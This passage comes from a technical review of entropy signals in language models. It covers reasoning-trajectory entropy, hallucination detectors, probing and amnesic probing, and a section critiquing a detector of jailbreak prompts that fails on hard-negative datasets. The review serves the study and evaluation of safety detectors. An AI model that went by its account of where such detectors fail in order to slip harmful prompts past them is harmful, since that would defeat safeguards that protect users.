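Jiang and colleagues checked whether the model had learned to raise its entropy just to create drops. They found that total rises and total drops stayed about equal, but the equation above guarantees this. They also found that entropy changed direction less often per response, 610 times after training against 1,013 with the correctness-only reward. But responses had shortened from 2,281 tokens to 1,324, so the rate per token hardly changed, from 0.44 to 0.46.

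### Resampling the answer after every step

Answer entropy doesn't depend on whether the model hesitates between "So" and "Therefore". Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, followed it through solutions to GSM8K problems:

1. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct writes one solution at a low temperature.
2. A script splits the solution at markers such as "Step 2:", or at sentences and line breaks if there are none.
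3. After each step, the model finishes the solution five times at a temperature of 0.7.
4. The script extracts the five final numbers and calculates their entropy.

Zhao calls a solution monotone if its answer entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. On 300 problems, monotone solutions were correct 68.8% of the time and the others 46.8%. The total drop in entropy from the first step to the last had no significant correlation with correctness (−0.06). Zhao concludes that the shape of the trajectory matters rather than the size of the drop.

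| Model and problems | Monotone (%) | Accuracy, monotone (%) | Accuracy, others (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 73.7 | 68.8 | 46.8 | 21.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, all 1,319 test problems | 68.1 | 93.2 | 81.7 | 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 500 harder problems (MATH-500) | 27.0 | 63.7 | 30.4 | 33.3 |
| Mistral-7B, 300 from GSM8K | 39.7 | 72.3 | 37.6 | 34.7 |

In every run, more rises in entropy went with lower accuracy. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 63.7% with no rises to 43.4% with one, 24.2% with two and 9.7% with three or more.

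The size of the gap is much less certain. Qwen's overall accuracy was 63.0% on the 300 problems but about 89.5% on the full set they came from. Chance can't explain this difference, so the set-up must have changed, but Zhao doesn't say how. Three more runs of 300 problems with other random seeds also had higher accuracy, and gave gaps of 8.3, 13.8 and 5.2 points, a mean of 9.1. Together with the full run, they suggest a gap of around 10 points on GSM8K rather than 22.

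The paper's error analysis also contains a mistake. It reports that 42 of the 79 non-monotone solutions were correct, which would be 53.2%, but its reported accuracy of 46.8% and its recall figure both imply 37, so 42 must be the number that were wrong.

### What makes an answer trajectory rise

A solution counts as monotone if its entropy never rises, even if it never falls. If a problem is so easy that all five completions agree after the first step, the entropy can be zero throughout. The solution is then monotone, its total drop is zero, and it is probably correct. On a harder problem, the completions may start scattered and settle on a wrong answer, which gives a large drop. Difficulty alone could therefore make monotonicity predict accuracy while the total drop doesn't.

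Zhao tried to rule this out with a regression that controlled for question length, solution length and agreement among three independent solutions. Monotone solutions still had 2.4 times the odds of being correct (95% interval 1.4 to 4.0). This is the best evidence that the trajectory adds information. But agreement among three solutions is a coarse measure of difficulty, and the regression covers only the first 300 problems.

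Five samples are also very few. When all five completions yield an answer, the entropy can take only seven values: 0, 0.50, 0.67, 0.95, 1.05, 1.33 and 1.61 nats. If one answer differs after a unanimous step, entropy rises by 0.50 nats. The smallest possible rise is about 0.105 nats, so it's unsurprising that every tolerance from 0 to 0.10 gave identical results, which Zhao presents as a sign of robustness.

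Sampling noise alone can make measured entropy rise. Suppose a model's certainty never changes, and at every step it would give one answer 90% of the time and another 10% of the time. With five samples per step, a solution measured at three points would count as monotone 48% of the time, and one measured at five points only 18% of the time. Longer solutions are therefore less likely to count as monotone, even when the model's certainty is constant.

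In Zhao's data, 81.2% of solutions with at most three steps were monotone, compared with 64.7% of those with six or more. After controlling for length, the correlation between monotonicity and correctness on the 300 problems was 0.18. Zhao doesn't report this control for MATH-500, where the gap was larger and the problems vary more in difficulty.

Solution length is also a strong baseline. One way to grade a reliability signal is to answer the problems it ranks highest first, gradually add the rest, and average the error rate along the way. By this measure, where lower is better, preferring solutions with fewer steps scored 0.310, monotonicity 0.311 and the entropy after the last step 0.313. But with 73.7% of the problems answered, monotonicity reached 68.8% accuracy and step count 65.6%. That cut-off favors monotonicity because it is exactly the share of solutions that were monotone.

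Voting worked even better. When Zhao sampled three complete solutions to each problem and kept the 73.7% of problems with the most agreement, accuracy was 70.6%. Voting used a measured 831 tokens per problem, compared with an estimated 1,500 for the entropy method. The advantage of the entropy method is that it shows the step where agreement broke down, which may help someone find the mistake.

Zhao also reports that a confidence score based on token probabilities becomes less well calibrated at later steps, with the calibration error rising from 0.186 to 0.312. But at the first step the score was between 0.802 and 0.818 for every problem, so the error was just the difference between about 0.81 and the model's accuracy. Only long solutions have an eighth step. If the score stays nearly constant, as Zhao says it does, the larger error means that long solutions were less often correct, not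 necessarily that confidence changed during any of them.

### Mutual-information peaks at "thinking tokens"

In *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025) estimated the mutual information between the hidden state at each generated token and the correct answer. The estimate jumped at a few tokens, often words such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Therefore", which they call thinking tokens.

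The estimator is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). It compares the pairwise similarities among hidden states with those among answers, and is high when pairs with similar hidden states also have similar answers. HSIC avoids the difficulty of estimating mutual information in high dimensions, but it measures statistical dependence as a score rather than in bits.

The distinction matters here because the true mutual information cannot jump. A mathematics question determines its correct answer, and Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last state of many transformers identifies the whole question, so that state carries all the information about the answer before the model writes a word. A peak in HSIC more plausibly means that the states have become arranged in a way that matches the answers.

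Qian and colleagues then stopped the models from generating thinking tokens. Accuracy fell, whereas blocking other tokens did little harm. This is evidence that the words matter, but blocking "Wait" also changes all the text that follows, including whether the model checks its work, so it would probably lower accuracy even if the hidden state at "Wait" held nothing special. Another intervention tests the states more directly by passing the hidden state at such a token through part of the network a second time. They report that this improved reasoning.

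Guan and colleagues instead stop the reasoning early when the same kind of word becomes frequent. Both findings can hold if an occasional "Wait" leads to a useful check but a long run of them means the model is stuck.

### Attention entropy

An attention head gives the current token and those before it weights that add up to one. Attention entropy is the entropy of these weights. It reaches log n when the head spreads its attention evenly over n tokens.

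In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) average the attention weights over all heads in a layer before taking the entropy. If one head attends only to the first word of a question and another only to the last, each has an entropy of zero, but their average has an entropy of one bit. A high value can therefore mean that individual heads spread their attention widely or that focused heads attend to different positions.

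Attention entropy and token entropy can move in opposite directions. Adeseye and colleagues compared the first and last fifths of the answers that their four small models gave to TruthfulQA:

| Model | Token entropy, first fifth | Token entropy, last fifth | Attention entropy, first fifth | Attention entropy, last fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.87 | 0.48 | 1.45 | 2.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.00 | 1.77 | 2.05 |
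| Gemma-3-1B | 0.51 | 1.00 | 2.05 | 2.62 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.53 | 2.25 |

Attention entropy rose in all four models, while token entropy fell in two and rose in two. Adeseye and colleagues interpret the rise in attention entropy as attention becoming more diffuse, but the maximum possible entropy also rises as the text grows. In an answer of average length from Llama, the available text grows from about 80 tokens in the first fifth to 370 in the last. This raises the maximum by 1.5 nats, while the measured entropy rose by less than half that amount.

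Wang and colleagues asked whether attention entropy differs between correct and incorrect answers. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recall relevant facts and then answer multiple-choice benchmark questions on science (SciQ), mathematics (MathQA) and logic (LogiQA). They recorded attention entropy in layers 3, 14 and 22 at 101 evenly spaced points in each answer.

On SciQ, average entropy barely distinguished correct answers from wrong ones, although entropy fell more clearly towards the end of correct ones. The standard deviation of entropy within an answer was more informative. It was higher for wrong answers at layers 3 and 22 on all three benchmarks, and at layer 14 on MathQA and LogiQA. Wang and colleagues tracked the share of near-zero values in the hidden states in the same way, but it gave no consistent signal. They claim only an association, since they didn't intervene on the model.

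Length could produce the difference here too. Taking 101 points from every answer equalises the number of measurements but not the amount of text they span. If a head always spread its attention evenly over the text, its entropy would rise by 0.7 nats as the text grew from 100 to 200 tokens and by 2.3 nats as it grew from 100 to 1,000. The longer answer would show more variation even though the head behaved the same way in both. Comparing correct and wrong answers of similar length would show how much of the association remains.

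## Detecting wrong answers and jailbreak prompts from layer-wise entropy

Entropy profiles vary with the text a model is writing, so researchers have tried using them to detect wrong answers and harmful prompts. Several detectors reach an AUROC above 0.9, but it is much less clear whether they respond to falsehood or harm, or to something simpler that correlates with them, such as length.

### Three entropies per layer

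*TriLens* tries to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or that the supplied text doesn't support. At every layer, it applies the logit lens to the attention block's output, the feed-forward block's output and the residual stream, and keeps only the entropy of each result. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers, so each answer is represented by 96 numbers. A small neural network learns to turn these into a hallucination score.

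The paper tests three models (Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B) on four question-answering datasets (HaluEval, SQuAD 2.0, HotpotQA and TriviaQA). Each dataset contributes 10,000 examples, half of them hallucinations, and 80% of these are for training. Averaging the reported AUROCs over the 12 combinations of model and dataset gives:

| Detector | Input for Llama-3-8B | Needs training examples | Mean AUROC |
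|---|---|---|---|
| Three entropies per layer, neural network | 96 numbers | Yes | 0.91 |
| Three entropies per layer, logistic regression | 96 numbers | Yes | 0.88 |
| ICR Probe | 32 numbers describing residual-stream updates | Yes | 0.79 |
| SAPLMA | Hidden states, 4,096 numbers per layer | Yes | 0.77 |
| Semantic entropy probe | Hidden states | Yes | 0.69 |
| Average output entropy | Output probabilities | No | 0.68 |
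| Perplexity | Output probabilities | No | 0.63 |
| LLM-Check | Attention weights | No | 0.55 |

The three-entropy network had the highest AUROC in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA, where SAPLMA, a probe on full hidden states, scored 0.83 against the network's 0.81.

The residual-stream entropy at each layer can be calculated from that layer's hidden state, so an ideal probe on hidden states from every layer would do at least as well as one on the residual-stream entropies. But the real probes had only 8,000 training examples, and 96 relevant numbers are easier to learn from than thousands of raw hidden-state values. SAPLMA also uses only selected layers, and a single hidden state doesn't show what each block contributed. A linear probe on hidden states from all layers would be a closer comparison.

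The residual-stream entropies alone gave an average AUROC of 0.87. Adding the attention entropies raised this to 0.90, and adding the feed-forward entropies instead raised it to 0.89. *TriLens* suggests that the attention and feed-forward blocks favour different tokens when a model hallucinates. But adding a direct measure of their disagreement to the three entropies improved the AUROC by only 0.001 on average, which gives that explanation little support.

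The results also contain an unexplained discrepancy. In a set of control experiments, the same kind of neural network on the same three entropies averaged 0.87, not 0.91, and did slightly worse than logistic regression. If the lower figure is right, the detector's lead over the ICR Probe shrinks from the reported 12 points to about 8, which is still a wide margin.

### Answers the model didn't write

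*TriLens* seems to have tested hallucination detection at least partly on answers that the tested model didn't write, although a model's hallucinations are wrong answers it generates itself. The paper extracts the entropies in a "teacher-forced" pass, in which the model reads a finished answer instead of generating one. HaluEval supplies both right and wrong answers, and the paper uses its labels directly. It doesn't describe how it obtained the answers for HotpotQA and TriviaQA.

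The model would usually have given its own wrong answer a fairly high probability, but a supplied answer may contain wording the model would never have chosen, and entropy could be reacting to that wording. The results don't fit the simplest version of this explanation, in which entropy just tracks how unexpected the text is to the model. Perplexity measures that directly, and it barely beat chance on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.59.

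Other surface differences could still explain these results. When *TriLens* tested the residual-stream entropy of one layer at a time, the best layer for Gemma was the second of 42 on HaluEval and the third on SQuAD 2.0. The logit lens is least reliable this early, and two or three layers seem unlikely to be enough to establish whether an answer is true. The entropy more likely reflects punctuation, phrasing or length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that hallucinated answers are consistently longer than correct ones, in HaluEval as well as in its main datasets. SQuAD 2.0 also mixes answerable and unanswerable questions. If its labels mark that difference, a detector could score well by recognising the type of question without evaluating the answer.

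*LLM Microscope* avoids the problem by testing six models on answers that they generated themselves, to TriviaQA questions and to multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Its classifier, a random forest, receives the logit-lens entropy at every layer along with the rank and probability of the token that the model chose. Three of the models also appear in *TriLens*, which allows a rough comparison on TriviaQA:

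| Model | *TriLens* | *LLM Microscope* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.81 | 0.83 |

The AUROC is lower for two of the three models, even though the classifier has additional information about the chosen token. We would expect this if supplied answers are easier to classify, but the two papers also used different classifiers, training sets and proportions of wrong answers, so we can't tell from this comparison what caused the difference.

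*LLM Microscope* also compares its lens features with the hidden states of the best single layer. The lens features had the higher AUROC in 11 of 12 cases, but the higher accuracy in only six. The hidden-state AUROCs are all below the corresponding accuracies, while all but one of the lens AUROCs are above theirs. This could happen if the hidden-state AUROCs were computed from yes-or-no predictions instead of graded scores. If so, those AUROCs understate how well the hidden states perform, and the accuracies don't favor either method.

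The tuned lens estimates the final prediction better at each layer, but this evidently doesn't help a classifier tell correct answers from wrong ones. On the three models where the paper tried it, the tuned lens scored up to 0.03 below the logit lens.

### The same timing at a different level

One idea behind these detectors is that a model processes an uncertain answer differently, perhaps by needing more layers to settle on it. Kim, Yoo and Oh tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), using a tuned lens on five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. The models answered with a single letter. At each layer, Kim and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of the possible letters to sum to one, then tracked the probability of the letter that the model finally chose.

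On average, the probability of the chosen letter rose abruptly at the same layers for right and wrong answers. The layer at which the top letter stopped changing also had a similar distribution for both.

Wrong answers tended to settle slightly later than correct ones. Across 85 combinations of model and dataset (some datasets appear in several versions), the correlation between being wrong and settling late ranged from −0.17 to 0.48. Kim and colleagues write that 97% of the correlations are positive and 80% are below 0.3, but the values they list give 95% and 68%. If half the answers were wrong and settling layers followed a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.3 would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.67, so timing alone would usually be a weak detector of wrong answers.

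But after the abrupt rise, the chosen letter's probability stayed lower for wrong answers. Suppose all four letters start at 25%, and at layer 20 the chosen one jumps to 90% for a right answer and 60% for a wrong one, while the other three share the rest equally. Both answers settle at the same layer, but from then on the entropy is 0.63 bits for the right answer and 1.60 bits for the wrong one, so a threshold of 1 bit would separate them.

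The entropies of right and wrong answers overlap much more than this in real data, but a classifier can combine many layers. If mean entropy at one layer differs between right and wrong answers by one standard deviation, that layer's AUROC is about 0.76. Combining four such layers with independent noise would raise the AUROC to 0.92. Entropies at neighbouring layers are correlated, so the actual gain is smaller. Still, a detector like the one in *TriLens* can work well even if every answer settles at the same layer, because logistic regression uses a weighted sum of the entropy levels.

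Kim and colleagues conclude that their findings challenge simple methods of detecting uncertainty. That is fair for methods based on when an answer settles, but methods based on confidence could still work because of the difference in height. They also suggest that timing might become more informative as models become more competent, because the timing gap was larger on datasets where a model did better. However, this pattern was clear in only two of the five models, and the larger models showed no significant trend.

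The single-letter results might not hold for longer answers. *TriLens* also trained a classifier on how far each layer's prediction was from the final one, which is closer to a measure of timing. On Llama-3-8B, this classifier reached AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, lower than the full set of entropies on every dataset, though the full set has three times as many features. Compared with the residual-stream entropies alone, the distance features did slightly better on TriviaQA (0.87 against 0.85) and worse on the other three datasets. The distance features also depend partly on confidence, so their success doesn't contradict the single-letter results.

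### A harmful-prompt detector that reverses

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's safety training. In *What Intermediate Layers Know*, Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of jailbreaks in the entropy trajectory across a prompt's tokens. They fixed a layer, applied the logit lens without the final normalisation at every position, and measured whether entropy tended to rise or fall along the prompt. Their most successful score, monotonicity, measures how consistently entropy moves in one direction.

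The experiment compared three collections of harmful requests (AdvBench, HarmBench and StrongREJECT) with two collections of harmless prompts (UltraChat and the harmless part of WildJailbreak). About 69% of the way through the layers, monotonicity distinguished harmful from harmless prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.941 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.759 on Gemma-7B. Harmful prompts were associated with falling entropy in Llama and Qwen but rising entropy in Gemma, so the direction had to be set separately for each model.

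They then replaced the harmless prompts with ones from JailbreakBench that resemble harmful requests, such as "Explain how to dispose of hazardous medical waste." The mean AUROC fell to 0.348 for Llama, 0.347 for Qwen and 0.436 for Gemma. These are the Llama results for each pair of datasets:

| Harmless prompts | AdvBench | HarmBench | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.936 |
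| UltraChat | 0.971 | 0.956 | 0.790 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Nikolenko and colleagues attribute the drop to overlap between the harmless and harmful prompts. Overlap can lower an AUROC to 0.5, but not to 0.09. An AUROC of 0.09 means that the harmless prompt gets the more "harmful" score in 91% of harmless-harmful pairs. Reversing the score would work well for this pair of datasets but very badly for the others.

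In the table, the datasets seem to lie roughly along a single scale. JailbreakBench's harmless prompts are at one end, together with AdvBench's harmful ones. HarmBench, StrongREJECT and UltraChat follow, and WildJailbreak's harmless prompts are at the other end. Because harmless prompts are at both ends with harmful ones in between, the score can't measure harmful intent, and no single threshold would separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

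Nikolenko and colleagues partly accept this. They write that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether its meaning is harmful, and they describe their work as a diagnosis rather than a finished detector. Yet in their abstract they present the entropy features as encoding harmful intent. They also didn't check whether any prompt led to a harmful response, and the Llama and Gemma models were base versions, without the safety training that a jailbreak is supposed to defeat. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about successful jailbreaks.

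### What the trend may be measuring

Prompt length could produce much of this pattern. The paper's main text defines monotonicity as the share of steps in the harmful direction, but its appendix describes it as upward movement relative to total movement. The appendix definition fits the paper's example better, because an 11-word prompt scores 0.297, which can't be a share of so few steps.

Under the appendix definition, the downward share of all movement is

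½ + (first entropy − last entropy) / (2 × total movement).

Total movement keeps growing as a prompt gets longer, but the difference between the first and last entropies can't exceed the maximum entropy. The downward share of the movement therefore tends towards one half in long prompts. If entropy changes by 1 bit at every step and ends 4 bits below where it started, the downward share is 0.67 after 12 steps and 0.52 after 100. A short harmless request would then look more "harmful" than a long one. Counting steps has a similar problem if entropy falls mainly at the start of a prompt, because later tokens dilute the initial fall.

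The four JailbreakBench prompts printed in the paper are 8 to 11 words long. Nikolenko and colleagues balanced the number of harmless and harmful prompts, but they don't report matching them by length. An easy first test of this explanation would be to compare each dataset's position on the scale with its typical prompt length.

Some of the paper's other results also point to simple properties of the prompt. In Llama, the maximum entropy at the first layer alone reached a mean AUROC of 0.930. A maximum can only stay the same or rise as tokens are added, so it depends on prompt length, and first-layer predictions involve little processing beyond the token itself. Average entropy at the last layer scored 0.912 for Llama and 0.919 for Qwen, despite the paper's claim that such averages carry little signal. These figures are high enough to need an explanation, though they may be somewhat inflated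 because the appendix seems to use a separately chosen direction for each feature.

The monotonicity results also give only weak support to the claim that the signal is concentrated in the intermediate layers. In Llama, monotonicity already scored 0.931 at the fifth of 32 layers, compared with 0.941 at the layer used in the main results. In Qwen, it still scored 0.929 at the last layer.

Nikolenko and colleagues leave the most useful comparisons to future work, including perplexity, prompt length, wording, topic, hidden-state probes and the probabilities of the first output tokens. A classifier given only the prompt's words might separate requests for dangerous instructions from ordinary chat. A hidden-state probe would show whether the entropies lose information that the layer contains. Without these baselines, an AUROC of 0.94 doesn't establish that entropy trends add anything.

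### Semantic entropy probes

Another approach trains a probe to predict entropy rather than giving it entropy as input. Semantic entropy is like answer entropy, but it is computed over groups of sampled answers that share a meaning. If the answers are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", they form one group, so the semantic entropy is zero.

Estimating semantic entropy by sampling and comparing answers takes a lot of compute. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which Kossen and colleagues introduced in 2024 to reduce that compute. A trained probe predicts semantic entropy from a hidden state, so it needs only one pass through the model. Training uses entropy computed from sampled answers as the target, so nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong.

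Semantic entropy can detect only some errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its semantic entropy is zero, and even a perfect probe would measure no uncertainty.

Semantic entropy probes now mostly serve as a baseline. In *TriLens*, they scored between 0.61 and 0.77, behind SAPLMA on average. That comparison may be unfair to the probes, because semantic entropy measures the spread of the model's own answers to a question and is the same whether a researcher then supplies a right or wrong answer. Semantic entropy measured by sampling is also still used as a baseline, for example in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025).

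*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test of 16 hallucination detectors on 17 datasets, using answers that the tested models generated. Performance depended heavily on the task and the model. Detectors with access to a model's internal states could score higher than the others, but they didn't do so reliably.

### Controls for a detection claim

**Matched length.** Length is the easiest alternative explanation to test, and it can be a strong one. In 15,443 pairs of answers to financial questions, *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026) found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and faithful ones 35.0. *HalluCXR* (2026), which studies models that interpret chest X-rays, reached an AUROC of 0.843 from response length alone. Adding confidence, question type and one other feature raised it only to 0.858. But length was useless for narrowly targeted questions, where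 all the responses were short.

A detector's scores may not depend on response length even when longer responses contain more errors. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), one model's hallucination rate rose from 0.27 in the shortest fifth of responses to 0.85 in the longest, but the uncertainty measures showed no consistent dependence on length.

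Researchers can check whether a detector depends on answer length by calculating its AUROC separately for answers of similar length. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for a detector that uses internal states and finds AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.980 across four length bands. The band with the longest answers runs from 174 to 854 characters, so length could still affect the AUROC within it. In the longest tenth of answers, the AUROC was 0.865, but this was based on only 31 examples.

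*The First Token Knows* (2026) instead checks whether a detector's score still correlates with answer length when correctness is held fixed. For Llama on the PopQA dataset, holding correctness fixed shrank the correlation from −0.16 to −0.02, which suggests that the score was hardly tracking length itself. On TriviaQA, the correlation shrank only from −0.23 to −0.18.

**Hard negatives** are harmless or correct examples that resemble the ones a detector should catch. JailbreakBench provided them for harmful prompts and exposed a problem that six other pairs of datasets had not. For wrong answers, a researcher could pair each correct answer with a false one that has the same length and wording except for one fact. If the detector's AUROC drops to 0.5 on these pairs, it was probably relying on the form of the answers.

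**Unseen datasets.** A detector should also work on datasets it wasn't trained on. *TriLens* trained its classifier on one dataset and tested it on another, and the AUROC averaged 0.85, compared with 0.91 within the same dataset. On the same cross-dataset test, the ICR Probe averaged 0.74 and SAPLMA 0.68. This is good evidence that the classifier learned something general, but all four datasets contain short answers to questions, and if right and wrong answers differ in length or phrasing in the same way across them, that difference would transfer too. The jailbreak score also worked on several datasets before it failed on JailbreakBench. New datasets are most informative when the suspected shortcut no longer predicts the label.

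A claim about internal layers needs a baseline that uses only the output, such as the entropy at the last layer. In *TriLens*, last-layer entropy alone reached an AUROC of 0.86 for Llama-3-8B on HotpotQA and 0.83 on TriviaQA, higher than all six of the paper's baselines. Using the residual-stream entropies from all 32 layers raised the scores only to 0.91 and 0.85. The earlier layers mattered more on HaluEval, where the best single layer scored 0.73 and all layers together scored 0.87.

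The choice of tokens also matters for this baseline. Averaging output entropy over the whole answer scored only 0.67 and 0.59 for Llama on HotpotQA and TriviaQA. A weak version of the baseline can make the internal layers look more useful than they are. An average also discards how entropy is distributed over the tokens. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) found that this distribution still helped identify hallucinations after removing the difference in means, and its detector combines the mean with the maximum.

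*LLM Microscope* compared classifiers trained on the earlier layers with classifiers trained on the last layer alone. Those trained on the earlier layers had a higher AUROC in every model, although the last layer's entropy and the probability it gave the chosen token were the most important features on TriviaQA.

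## Whether entropy readings track causes inside the model

A detector works as long as entropy correlates with wrong answers or harmful prompts. Explaining how a model arrived at an answer takes more. Take the tense of a verb. It may be extractable from a layer's activations, the model may use it to choose the next word, and it may reach the output through one particular attention head. Each of these claims needs different evidence:

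| Claim about tense | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| It is extractable | A probe predicts tense on new examples better than a suitable baseline |
| The model uses it | Changing the tense information in the activations changes the output more than an equally large, unrelated change does |
| It moves along a particular path | The effect survives when only that path can carry the change, and disappears when that path alone is blocked |

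Probe accuracy, usable information and description length all measure how well a property can be extracted from a model's representations. An entropy profile doesn't show even that a particular property can be extracted, because distributions over entirely different tokens can have the same entropy.

### Properties that the task doesn't need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed that networks encode properties that can't help with their task. They trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. A second version contained only singular subjects, and a third contained only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same networks on equally large samples of ordinary data.

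Probes did about equally well whether the network was trained with the probed property held constant or trained ordinarily. For one LSTM network, accuracy on tense was 82.8% after training with constant tense and 82.9% after ordinary training, compared with 50% for guessing. The figures were 78.8% and 79.5% for whether the subject was singular or plural, and 75.5% and 76.1% for whether the object was.

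Much of this information came from the pretrained word embeddings that the networks started with. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the network on the full dataset with random embeddings instead, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, so the network preserved some information about tense even without pretrained embeddings.

These networks were not transformers, but a property can also stay extractable in a transformer's residual stream without any later layer using it.

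### Removing a property and watching the output

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use directly by deleting a property from BERT's activations. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe relies on. For a direction u of length one, this replaces each activation h with h − (h · u)u.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
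4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the model and measure how its predictions change.

Any damage to the activations could make predictions worse, so as a control they also removed the same number of random directions. The table gives results for BERT's last layer on the task of predicting the word at each position. The input included the word itself, and BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94%.

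| Property | Probe accuracy (%) | Most common label (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
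| Starts of phrases | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Ends of phrases | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could easily find where phrases start and end, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using it. Across the six properties, they also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and the property's importance (p = 0.871), and concluded that high probe accuracy does not imply that the model uses the property.

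The phrase boundaries support that conclusion better than the correlation does. With only six properties, a correlation would have to be nearly perfect to be significant. The order of the properties by accuracy loss is also exactly their order by number of directions removed, so the loss partly measures how much of the activation was deleted. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations at random was almost as harmful as removing dependency labels. If we measure importance as the loss beyond that of random removal, the rank correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58, which is still far from significant.

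Elazar and colleagues also removed properties from earlier layers. Removing coarse part-of-speech tags hurt BERT's predictions of hidden words most around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could extract the tags accurately only towards the last layers. The layer where a property is easiest to extract may therefore not be the one where it most affects predictions.

Later layers can also rebuild information that an experimenter removes. When the input words were visible, removing coarse tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only about 6 to 13 points. A removal that leaves the output unchanged therefore doesn't prove that the model doesn't use the property.

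### What else the removal damages

The main objection to amnesic probing is that it removes more than the property it targets. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when a perfect probe for the property exists. If the property correlates with the model's task, a probe trained to separate the classes by the widest margin may also rely on task features, because using both kinds of feature widens the margin.

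Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for a person's profession and one for gender, and a classifier looks only at the sign of the profession coordinate. A probe for gender should use the direction (0, 1), but because the two correlate in the training data, it learns (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction has the following effect on two people with the same profession:

| | Before removal | After removal |
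|---|---|---|
| Person A (profession, gender) | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| Person B (profession, gender) | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) |

The classifier now gives person A the wrong profession. In amnesic probing, this error would count as evidence that the classifier had used gender, but the classifier had ignored gender until the removal mixed the two coordinates. In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, removal destroyed more task information as the correlation grew, until some classifiers did no better than chance.

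Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with the original removal method and with two that are more careful. For each label, mean projection removes the direction from the average of all other activations to the average for that label. LEACE removes all linear information about the labels and has a stronger theoretical guarantee. Each table cell gives word accuracy after removing the property, followed by word accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

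| Removal method | Dependency labels (%) | Fine tags (%) | Coarse tags (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so the experiment gave no evidence that BERT used them. With the other two methods, targeted removal always did more harm than random removal. BERT therefore seems to use syntax, but removing dependency labels causes a loss of 7 to 15 points instead of 87, and fine tags matter more than dependency labels.

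Even these methods can't separate a property from everything that correlates with it. Determiners such as "the" are more common than most nouns, so the difference between their average activations may reflect word frequency as well as part of speech. The random control is also too mild, because 41 random directions out of 768 contain on average only 5% of the activations' squared length, while the directions between class averages may contain far more. A better control would remove unrelated directions and change the activations by the same amount.

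### Neurons that change entropy but not the ranking

Entropy differs from tense or part of speech in that it belongs to the model's prediction, not to the text. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied neurons in the last feed-forward block that help to set it. These entropy neurons work as follows:

1. The neuron adds a multiple of its output weights to the residual stream.
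2. The weights point almost entirely along directions that the output matrix nearly ignores. GPT-2 Small has about a dozen such directions out of 768.
3. The vector gets longer, but its raw product with the output matrix barely changes.
4. The final normalisation divides the whole vector by a measure of its size, which shrinks the part that the output matrix responds to.
5. The logits all shrink by about the same factor. The distribution flattens and its entropy rises, but the tokens stay in nearly the same order, as in the three-token example of logit scale.

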